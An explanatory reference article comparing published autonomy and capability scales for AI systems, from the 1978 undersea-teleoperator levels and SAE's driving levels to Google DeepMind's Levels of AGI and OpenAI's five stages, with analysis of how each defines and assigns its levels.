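# Published autonomy scales for AI agents and general AI systems

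## Background: agents, autonomy and numbered scales

An autonomy scale for artificial intelligence (AI) is a numbered list of levels that describe how independently an AI system works. Since 2023, laboratories, academic researchers, software developers and consultancies have published many of these scales, as well as related ones that rank systems by how capable or general they are. Most have five or six levels. At the lowest level, a person does nearly all the work. The highest level is software that runs without supervision on some scales and software that outperforms every human on others. Engineers developed the format before these AI systems existed, first for remote-controlled undersea vehicles and later for cars.

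### Basic terms

Researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how people evaluate agents, compares two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LLMs (large language models) are the kind of AI model behind chatbots. OpenAI's definition focuses on the result for the user, while Anthropic's focuses on what directs the software as it works. A looser definition is enough for comparing scales: an AI agent is software built around an AI model that takes actions in an environment, usually by calling tools over several steps. A tool is any other software the model can use, such as a web browser or an email program. For example, a chatbot that lists Friday's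 train departures is only answering a question, but a program that opens the railway's website, compares fares, fills in the form and buys the ticket is an agent.

The word's vagueness causes problems for users. Shome and colleagues, whose 2026 study Lassiter and Bent summarize, found that people working with agents were unsure what the agents could do and what their own role should be. Some hesitated to type an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go in carrying it out.

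Capability, or performance, is how well a system does a task, and authors often measure it against people who do that task. A translation program that makes fewer errors than most professional translators has high capability at translation. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance. The translation program has very little generality, while an assistant that can also plan a week's meals, explain a tax form and repair a spreadsheet has much more. The higher the required performance, the less general the same assistant will look. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines generality in this way and calls performance "depth" and generality "breadth". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, but it has no agreed exact definition,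 and the paper discusses nine prominent ones.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, an essay on when machine teammates should refuse an instruction, gives two examples. A grammar checker suggests corrections as someone types but changes nothing until the writer accepts them. A robot vacuum maps and cleans a room alone, and needs a person only to deal with a new obstacle or to restart it after a pause. The vacuum has more autonomy, though few people would consider it more intelligent.

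*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy more narrowly, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. On this definition, a developer can give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it consult the user before every action. The user can also be another AI agent. An agent that clears each step with a supervising agent, with no person watching either of them, therefore has low autonomy on this definition but high autonomy in the ordinary sense.

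Agency is the capacity to form and carry out intended actions. Feng and colleagues use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, and point out that agency depends partly on the tools a system has. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator, and works through large volumes of sums in the background of an application without supervision, has little agency but a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops for feedback as it works has a lot of agency and little autonomy. Not everyone distinguishes the two terms. Mirsky introduces "a scale of AI agency levels" but presents it under the heading "Autonomy Levels of an Artificial Agent".

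### Two older scales

The usual starting point is Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on machines that a person operates from a distance. Human divers were then approaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could work alone on the seabed, so the practical problem was how much of the job a computer could take over from an operator at the surface. Sheridan and Verplank laid out the options as ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a condensed version familiar in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In that version, the human does everything at level 1, and the computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2. At higher levels, the computer does more of the choosing and acting, and the human has less right to approve, veto or hear about the result. At level 10,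 the computer does the whole task without human assistance or direction.

Sheridan recalled in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank wanted the list to counter the then-popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them. Sheridan answered that the original report was never meant to give any.

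Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objected that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy implies that more autonomy for the computer means less control for the person. He proposed separate dimensions for automation and human control, so that designers could aim for high levels of both.

The other model came from cars. The engineering association SAE International first issued its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, numbered J3016, in 2014. The 2021 edition sets out six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the system steers, controls the speed or does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to stand ready, but Level 4 systems, unlike Level 5 systems, work only under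 stated conditions, such as in one district or on one type of road.

The SAE scheme works as well as it does because driving is one task with a few parts: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it, and taking over when something fails. Each level specifies whether the driver or the system does each part. AI agents have no comparable task. The same agent may book a train and rewrite a program, and nobody has listed the parts of everything a user might ask for. Levels for agents therefore have to be defined by something else, and published scales differ in what they use.

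SAE International also declines to use the word "autonomous". Its committee objected that people had stretched the term from independent decision-making to everything an automated vehicle does, and that even the most advanced driving system obeys its users rather than governing itself. Writers on AI agents have mostly kept the word and borrowed the numbered levels. Mirsky adapts her levels directly from the vehicle scale. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) trace one line of influence from the undersea report through J3016 to the AGI levels of Morris and colleagues in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a method for sorting a company's agents by risk.

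### What a level number can tell a reader

Levels form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. Level 4 is above level 2, but it is not twice as much of anything, just as a four-star hotel is not twice as comfortable as a two-star one. On the performance scale of Morris and colleagues, for instance, three successive thresholds lie at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. The gaps are 40 and 9 percentile points, and nobody knows which takes more work to cross. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, so if a system climbs one level in a year, a reader cannot infer that the next will also take a year.

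Ordinary arithmetic on levels is unsafe for the same reason. An average, for example, makes sense only if the steps between levels are equal. Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve kinds of risk and take the mean, but they also put any agent with at least one 3 in the highest risk tier, so that eleven mild scores cannot offset one grave danger. Under their published rules, the mean never affects the tier. A mean of 1.5 or more puts an agent in at least the middle tier, but an agent with that mean must have at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts it there. The tier therefore depends only on the highest score, and finding the highest score requires only that the levels be ordered.

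SAE International goes further and calls its level assignments "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that a higher number does not imply greater merit, more sophisticated technology or a later date of arrival. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system that drives on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. SAE International also rules out fractions such as 2.5, because each level is a definite division of duties between person and machine. "Nominal" is a little too strong, though, because the document elsewhere describes a step-wise progression through the levels. Moving up does hand more of the driving to the system, even though it doesn't imply that the system drives better or was harder to build.

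The shuttle example shows another limit of using a number alone. SAE International acknowledges that a machine's role and its operating conditions are independent, and that its taxonomy combines them into one set of levels for simplicity. For every level except 0 and 5, an accurate description must therefore include the conditions. "Level 4" on its own could mean a parking feature or a taxi that covers half a city. Similarly, a claim that an AI agent works unsupervised is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

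### What receives the level

The unit of grading is the thing a level is assigned to. For SAE International, this is the driving feature engaged at a given moment. One car may have a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 valet parking feature, and the driver may also switch them all off and drive at Level 0. The phrase "a Level 4 car" is therefore incorrect, strictly speaking, and SAE's document recommends longer phrases instead.

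AI scales vary more in what they grade, which may be a model, a deployed system (the model together with its tools, permissions and interface), a task, a single action, a result or a whole organization. The sentence "our coding agent is at level 3" could describe the model inside the product, the product with its current settings, one job it finished or the company that bought it. Their levels can easily differ. For example, two firms may build products on the same model, with one requiring a person's approval for every change to a file and the other requiring none. A scale that grades deployed systems by autonomy will place the two products several levels apart, while a scale that grades models will give them the same level.

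Anyone writing a scale also has to decide whether its levels describe a system's design or its recorded behavior. SAE International chose design, so its levels are "assigned, rather than measured", based on the manufacturer's intent. Its document states that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A Level 3 feature does not become a Level 4 feature when the person responsible for taking over falls asleep, and a prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. This keeps the categories stable, but the level shows only what the maker intends people to rely on, not whether the machine performs as intended.

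### The scales since 2023 and what they are for

The recent series of scales began in November 2023, when Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted their levels of AGI; the conference version followed in 2024. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported on a five-tier scale at OpenAI. It called DeepMind's scale "a very different ladder" and noted that, unlike OpenAI's, DeepMind's had no tier for AI doing the work of an organization.

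Attention turned to agents in 2025. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (April 2025) treats an agent's generality as a matter of degree. In June, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels named after the user's role, and Mirsky also published a scale that year. In 2026 the scales became more specialized. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (September 2026) defines five levels for software work and aligns them with Sheridan and Verplank's ten. Other scales published that year cover clinical work and mathematical results.

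Morris and colleagues proposed their scale to give people a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress toward AGI. SAE International had offered similar reasons for its scale for cars, including settling which systems a law or regulation covers. Feng and colleagues want developers to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately instead of letting it rise with capability. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. Liu and colleagues use the same five levels as Feng and colleagues to assess risk, rating the two lowest as low risk, the next two as medium and the highest as high.

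One scale can hardly serve all of these purposes. A developer can lower an agent's autonomy by adding a confirmation button, without changing the capability of the underlying model. An autonomy level is therefore useful for designing a product or judging its risks, but nearly useless for charting the progress of AI. A level based on performance against skilled adults could chart that progress, but a hospital or a bank could not use it to determine whether anyone will check the system's work. Morris and colleagues addressed this problem by publishing a separate list of autonomy levels alongside their levels of AGI.

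## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* contains two scales. One grades AI systems by their performance and the range of tasks they cover. The other describes ways to divide work between a person and an AI system. The 2023 paper has eight authors, who presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 and revised it in September 2025. It is a position paper that argues for a way of classifying systems and reports no experiments. The last author, Shane Legg, co-founded DeepMind. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), he coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

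### Six principles for defining AGI

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing definitions of AGI. Some require a machine to have a mind, while OpenAI's charter asks for "highly autonomous systems" that do most economically valuable work better than people. The researchers drew six principles from the strengths and weaknesses of all nine definitions.

The first principle is to judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes, so it doesn't have to think as people do or be conscious to qualify. Morris told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that there are "important scientific questions" about how language models produce their outputs, but that her team wanted a practical definition. The second principle is to consider performance and generality together, since a chess program can perform well with almost no generality.

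Third, the tasks should be cognitive and metacognitive, and physical ability is optional. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. This principle excludes the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

The fourth principle is to judge systems by their potential, so a system that can demonstrably do the tasks counts even if nobody has released it. Otherwise a change in the law or a company's safety decision could determine whether AGI exists. The fifth is ecological validity, which means that test tasks should resemble things people value doing in real life, even when they are harder to score than a multiple-choice exam. The last is to describe a path toward AGI instead of a single endpoint, and the levels follow from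 this principle.

### The matrix of performance and generality

The main scale is a table with six levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general. Narrow systems do one task or a small set of tasks. General systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level of performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
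| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant; detectors of abusive comments; language models at short essays and simple code | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults) | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
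| 4: Exceptional (at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults) | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman (outperforms 100% of humans) | AlphaFold (protein structure), AlphaZero and Stockfish (chess) | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled person, Levels 2 to 4 with skilled adults, and Level 5 with everyone. "Skilled" here means having the relevant skill at all. The paper's example is writing in English, where the comparison is only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The restriction matters most for uncommon skills. Most adults cannot read Portuguese, so a program that understood a tenth of a Portuguese newspaper would easily beat the median adult but still fall far short of Level 2 (Competent).

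At Level 5, the general column is open-ended because a system that outperforms all humans might also do things no human can. "Levels of AGI" gives decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as possible examples, which a list of human tasks could not cover. At lower levels, the narrow and general columns leave no room for a system of intermediate breadth, and critics have objected that generality is not a yes-or-no property.

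In 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues' *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" in a footnote, explaining only that the new word better captures the level. Morris and colleagues adopted the change in their September 2025 revision. Articles and papers from 2023 and 2024 use the original term, but the threshold is still the 99th percentile, so "Virtuoso AGI" and "Exceptional AGI" mean the same thing.

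### What "most tasks" leaves open

A narrow system gets its level from its performance on its own task. A general system gets the highest level whose threshold it meets on most tasks. To apply this rule, an evaluator needs a list of tasks and the share of them that counts as "most". Morris and colleagues specify the thresholds but not the list or the share.

Because the share of tasks that counts as "most" is unspecified, a system's rating can vary by a whole level. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a system performs at the Expert level on 40, at the Competent level on 35 and at the Emerging level on 25. It is Competent or better on 75 tasks, which makes it a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but an Emerging AGI if "most" means 90 percent.

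"Levels of AGI" is inconsistent about how many benchmark tasks a system must pass to reach a level. It says that a system passing "the majority" of a future benchmark would have the matching level for practical purposes. It gives no exact percentage but says thekind of threshold it has in mind would be very high, though probably below 100 percent, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. It also says that finding tasks people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. If the threshold is below 100 percent, however, a few failures would not be enough to show this.

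"Levels of AGI" also leaves its list of tasks open. It proposes that the list cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning new skills, and that people keep adding to it, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. The paper does not decide whether some tasks should be compulsory or whether the humans in the comparison may use tools. For a self-driving car, it argues that the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver.

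"Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark, on the grounds that building one is very complex and should involve many organizations and disciplines. Scientific American noted that the paper doesn't specify the tasks, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish human skill levels for comparison. Morris replied that finding the right tasks is "an active area of research". That is a reasonable answer for a position paper, but it means that two evaluators could follow the paper carefully and still assign the same model different levels.

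Morris has since described the levels more strictly. In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues wrote in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that a system's level is the "floor" of its general capabilities, with spikes of higher ability above it. "Jaggedness" is their word for an uneven profile of strengths and weaknesses compared with people's. A system that is Expert on 95 percent of tasks and Emerging on the rest would be an Expert AGI under most versions of the "most tasks" rule, but its floor is at Emerging.

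The paper's worked example shows how far apart floor and spike can be, using human results on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles as the baseline. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of the human experts in mathematics, roughly the top 3 percent, but 1.02 below the human average on the puzzles, roughly the bottom 16 percent. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, which is about the 68th percentile if human scores follow a normal distribution. If those two tests were the entire benchmark, the newer model would have a floor at Competent and the older one would not, even though both were far above Competent in mathematics. The numbers are meant only to illustrate the method, and the paper does not assign either model a level.

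### DALL-E 2: Expert on paper, perhaps Competent in use

The paper's most detailed rating is of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system from 2022 that draws pictures from written descriptions. Morris and colleagues estimate that it is at Level 3, Expert Narrow AI, because its images are better than most people can draw. They place it below Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced garbled text.

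"Levels of AGI" then suggests that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write descriptions, or prompts, that drew out its best work. It cites user studies of people struggling with prompts, and the existence of PromptBase, a marketplace where skilled prompt writers sell theirs. Few users would pay for prompts if they could get the best results themselves.

Two of the six principles give DALL-E 2 different ratings. Judging by potential makes it an Expert, because it can produce the images. Ecological validity favors testing it as people actually use it, which makes it Competent, the rating a buyer would usually care about more. "Levels of AGI" keeps Expert as the official rating and treats the difference as a reason to design benchmarks that approximate real use.

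The DALL-E 2 rating also shows how loosely the authors applied their thresholds. Level 3 requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which for drawing presumably means people who can draw. The paper compares DALL-E 2 with "most people", a much easier standard because most people draw badly. DALL-E 2 may well have met the stricter standard, but this comparison does not show it. The authors call this and other ratings estimates, and the rest of the table is best read as estimates too.

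Prompting has become easier since 2022, but a model's score can still depend heavily on the software around it. Forrester's September 2026 article *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the test organizer's harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9 percent with an OpenAI harness that improved its memory. The higher score counts under the principle of potential, although a customer without OpenAI's harness has a system that performs closer to the lower score.

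### The "Emerging AGI" rating

The general column of the matrix rates the chatbots of 2023. Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, such as mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy. The 2025 revision kept these ratings, so they still describe the models of 2023.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, comes closest to giving a current rating. Legg and Allan Dafoe helped write both this report and the original paper. The report first appeared in June 2026, and its text now cites results from that October. Its examples of what AI has achieved include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so mathematics no longer belongs on a list of weaknesses. The report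 equates AGI with the matrix's "Competent AGI" (Level 2) and describes current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)", so in these researchers' view no current model has reached Level 2.

Genewein and colleagues use a lower standard than the original: they compare AGI with the median human, whereas the 2023 matrix compares Competent (Level 2) systems with the median skilled adult. The difference doesn't affect their verdict, because a model that falls short of the easier standard also falls short of the harder one. It could matter later, because a future model might be an AGI by the 2026 wording before it reached Level 2 by the 2023 wording. Their verdict is a brief judgment, given without test scores or model names.

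### The separate table of autonomy levels

OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from capability because a very capable system can still work under close human direction. Their second table therefore lists six ways of dividing work between a person and an AI system. For each one, it also gives the capability levels at which successful deployment and adoption become possible or likely.

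| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that unlocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil; typing in a text editor | None |
| 1: AI as a Tool | The human fully controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | Revising a text with a grammar checker | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | AI takes on a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Having a language model summarize documents | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
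| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program that discusses the games | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: AI as an Expert | AI drives the interaction; the human gives guidance or does subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery, as in protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI |
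| 5: AI as an Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (not yet unlocked) | Likely: Exceptional AGI or artificial superintelligence |

Two of the level names can be confusing. "Expert" is Level 3 on the performance scale and Level 4 on the autonomy scale, with unrelated meanings. "Agent" refers only to the highest level of autonomy, but most people in the industry use the word for far less autonomous systems.

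The protein-folding example also fits its row poorly. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape when a scientist gives it a sequence. The scientist decides which protein to study and what to do with the answer, so the AI hardly drives the interaction. By the table's definitions, that looks more like a consultant than an expert. AlphaFold may be in row 4 because it predicts shapes so well, but that is a measure of capability, which "Levels of AGI" aims to separate from autonomy.

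Each row also lists new risks. People may lose skills when they use AI as a tool, and they may trust it too much as a consultant. They may treat an AI collaborator as a friend, and AI experts could displace workers on a large scale. The risks at Level 5 are misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the concentration of power. *Levels of AGI* also links risks to capability levels. It says Expert AGI will probably disrupt employment but make fewer mistakes than weaker systems, and it places most concerns about human extinction at Exceptional AGI and above.

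The central claim of *Levels of AGI* is that progress in capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people use. The paper uses driving as an example. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people will have reasons to drive manually, such as teaching a learner, holding a licensing exam, enjoyment, or bad weather that has blinded the sensors. Similarly, a bank might have a model that could run its payments alone but use it only to answer questions.

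"Levels of AGI" sets a lower performance threshold for general systems than for narrow ones at the same level of autonomy. For example, the use of AI as a consultant becomes likely with an Expert (Level 3) Narrow AI or an Emerging (Level 1) AGI. According to the paper, this is because general systems develop unevenly. A Level 1 general system may perform at Level 2 or 3 on some tasks, and people can give it more autonomy on those.

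### Testing the unlocking claim against the agents of 2026

In the last row of the table, Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous agents to become likely only with Exceptional AGI, which would match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. In September 2025, the table still listed personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". A few months later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's own account of its AI work, described 2025 as the year AI became a "proactive partner" and noted the rise of agentic systems. If Genewein and colleagues are right that no current model is a Competent AGI yet, agents came into wide use while general capability was still at Level 1, three levels below Exceptional AGI.

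Much of the gap comes from different meanings of the word "agent". Anthropic's definition, as Lassiter and Bent quote it, fits a system that a person watches throughout. Morris and colleagues write that an agent in the last row of the table must act as people intend without continuous oversight and must know when to consult them. Few products sold as agents in 2026 come with assurance that they can do both, so most belong in lower rows.

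Genewein and colleagues mention the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. An agent that drove such a job while an engineer only gave guidance would be at Autonomy Level 4. According to the table, even that level becomes likely only with Expert AGI. Placing the agent in this lower row therefore reduces the mismatch with the table but does not remove it.

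The authors' remark about uneven development explains more. The achievements Genewein and colleagues list for 2026 are concentrated in a few fields, mainly mathematics and software. In one, an AI system found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A model can be far better at programming than at most other things, and its users can leave it alone for longer when it programs. Table 2's Level 4 row allows for this by listing Exceptional Narrow AI as a possible route. The last row lists only general systems, as if full autonomy always required breadth.

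The last row includes no narrow systems, but the paper contains a counterexample. Morris and colleagues write that a car able to drive itself everywhere would probably be a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI. Such a car would need no human driver, so it would seem to count as fully autonomous at its task.

Breadth matters for some kinds of work. In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues argue that a very jagged system may be unable to carry out complex plans across several fields and so will keep needing people to fill the gaps. A personal assistant arranging a family's move to another city, for example, would have to compare schools, negotiate with a landlord, handle money and notice that one of the parents is unhappy with the plan. A weakness in any of these could spoil the result. A coding agent has a narrower job and can often find its own mistakes by running tests. It makes sense that unsupervised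 coding came earlier than the table suggests. An unsupervised personal assistant could still need something like the capability the authors specified.

"Unlocking" is also a misleading metaphor, because a company can release an autonomous product before the model is ready. Shome and colleagues, in the study that Lassiter and Bent summarize, found that some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. People had adopted those agents before the coordination assumed in the table was working.

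The last row lists levels at which full autonomy is "likely" but, unlike rows 1 to 4, none at which it is "possible". The agents of 2026 therefore do not strictly refute it by arriving early, but such a loose forecast is of little use for planning. The general claim has held up better than the row, since developers do give models more independence where the models are strong, and they still choose how much. However, the claim mistakenly ties autonomy to a system's overall level, when in practice people grant it task by task.

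### Who uses the scale

Google DeepMind uses the scale to define the scope of its research on preventing severe harm from AGI. Shah and colleagues, who describe the company's approach, took Exceptional AGI as their reference level. They planned for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including systems that act as agents, and left new risks from superintelligence for later work. They found it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030. They explained that the level was illustrative, because different harms depend on different capabilities and no single level marks where danger begins. This is more cautious than the original paper, which matched kinds of risk to levels.

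Genewein and colleagues borrow Competent AGI and superintelligence from the scale but change both definitions. They loosen the baseline for Competent AGI, and they require a superintelligent system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, whereas the matrix only requires it to outperform every individual human. They omit the levels in between, which they considered unnecessary for their purpose. Burnell and colleagues, who propose a way of testing cognitive abilities, call the 2023 levels a "first step".

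Legg has also started using a shorter scale without percentiles, which makes it easier to explain but harder to apply. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), whose notes link to the Levels paper, he described minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, up to devising new scientific theories or composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

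Researchers outside Google DeepMind have adapted the matrix. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the performance levels but adds a category of broad AI between narrow and general, and places the language models of its time between broad and general AI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) cites the six principles and defines only three levels, called Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate AGI. A system at the highest level improves itself without any human involvement, which makes autonomy part of the definition of a capability level. Morris and colleagues had tried to avoid this.

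Forrester and DeepMind both use the term "competent AGI" but define it differently. When Forrester announced in September 2026 that competent AGI had arrived, it was applying its own four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Forrester's competent AGI works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. DeepMind's must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, regardless of how closely people supervise it. GPT-6 Astra could therefore meet Forrester's definition without reaching Level 2 of the DeepMind matrix.

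## OpenAI's five stages from chatbots to organizations

OpenAI's scale lists five kinds of AI, from chatbots to software that does the work of an organization, each with a name and a few words of description. It doesn't use percentiles or rate narrow and general systems separately. The company showed the list to its employees at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later in *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the list and considered it unfinished. They planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board, and said they might change it.

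On July 23, OpenAI wrote about the list on X: "This is a work in progress and we'll share more soon" (quoted in Griffin, 2024, *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building*). OpenAI calls the five steps "levels". Some press accounts call them "stages", which avoids confusion with Google DeepMind's levels.

### The wording of the stages

OpenAI describes each stage in only a few words. Most of the detail comes from Bloomberg's report and from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who went through the stages in *How To Build The Future*, an interview that the startup investor Y Combinator released on November 8, 2024.

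| Stage | OpenAI's wording | Explanation in Bloomberg's report | Altman's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | The kind of AI available in 2024 | Chatbots |
| 2: Reasoners | "Human-level problem solving" | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools | Reasoners, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 model |
| 3: Agents | "Systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days taking actions for a user | Does longer tasks and asks people for help when it needs it |
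| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can come up with new innovations | Explores a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period, like a scientist |
| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The most advanced level | Does the same at the scale of a whole company |

### What changes at each step

The answers get better between stages 1 and 2. A chatbot and a reasoner can look identical to a user, but the reasoner has to solve "basic" problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a chemist without reference works or a computer can do much less than a chemist at work. The word "basic" is also vague, since it could cover anything from a logic puzzle to an exam question in the person's own field.

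Stage 3 adds action over time. OpenAI's wording, read literally, covers any program that can send an email. The phrase "several days" is much stricter but ambiguous, because an agent might run for three days either on a large job or while waiting for replies, and a fast agent might finish in an hour what would take a person a week. OpenAI's later *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by measuring tasks by how long a person would need.

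Stage 4 adds originality of the result, and the three descriptions of it set very different requirements. Olivier Toubia, a Columbia Business School professor whom Griffin quotes, argued that AI innovators already existed in some ways in 2024, because ChatGPT could suggest ideas for a product and then write code and promotional material for it. Those abilities are enough to "aid in invention", but to "come up with new innovations", the AI must have the new idea itself. Altman's scientist must also pursue a question for a long time, so a program that suggests one good experiment to a biologist has aided in invention without meeting his description.

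Stage 5 concerns how much work a system does and how many workers that work would normally take. Altman called it "slightly amorphous". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described it as collections of specialized agents that collaborate toward shared goals, according to TBPN Digest's *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap* (2025). The original wording is about what the system gets done, but Chen's description is about how it is built, so twenty agents that jointly process one clerk's invoices would fit his description without doing the work of an organization. Garry Tan, who interviewed Altman for Y Combinator, remarked that several agents correcting one another already look like an organization on a very small scale.

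No single property increases through all five stages. Capability rises from stage 1 to stage 2, but a stage 3 agent could spend days on errands that don't need doctorate-level thinking. Autonomy rises at stage 3, but a stage 4 AI that only aids an inventor may be less autonomous than a stage 3 agent. None of the descriptions mentions generality, so a stage 2 reasoner might be good only at physics. What is being graded also changes. Stages 1 and 2 can describe a model by itself, stage 3 needs a model with tools and permissions, stage 4 depends on what the system produces, and stage 5 may describe a group of systems.

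### Whether the order is necessary

Altman told Y Combinator that the list was OpenAI's "best guess roughly of the order of things". Unlike SAE International's driving levels, the stages are therefore numbered in the order OpenAI expected each kind of AI to arrive.

Reasoning can be expected to come before long-running action because errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step, it will finish about 99 percent of the time. A model that reasons well makes fewer mistakes and can catch some of them. Altman similarly predicted at a T-Mobile event in September 2024 that stage 2, which had taken a while to reach, would lead quickly to stage 3, as reported by McKay (2024) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models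 Will Accelerate the Path*.

This makes the order likely for one line of products, but other systems have developed differently. Mirsky's robot vacuum cleans a room alone but can neither converse nor solve problems at a doctoral level. OpenAI itself worked on robots and on agents that played video games several years before GPT-3, an early language model, so it had agents that took actions long before it had a chatbot. OpenAI's wording does not restrict the scale to general-purpose systems built on language models. A defender could argue that the scale was only ever about such systems, and the restriction would be sensible to add.

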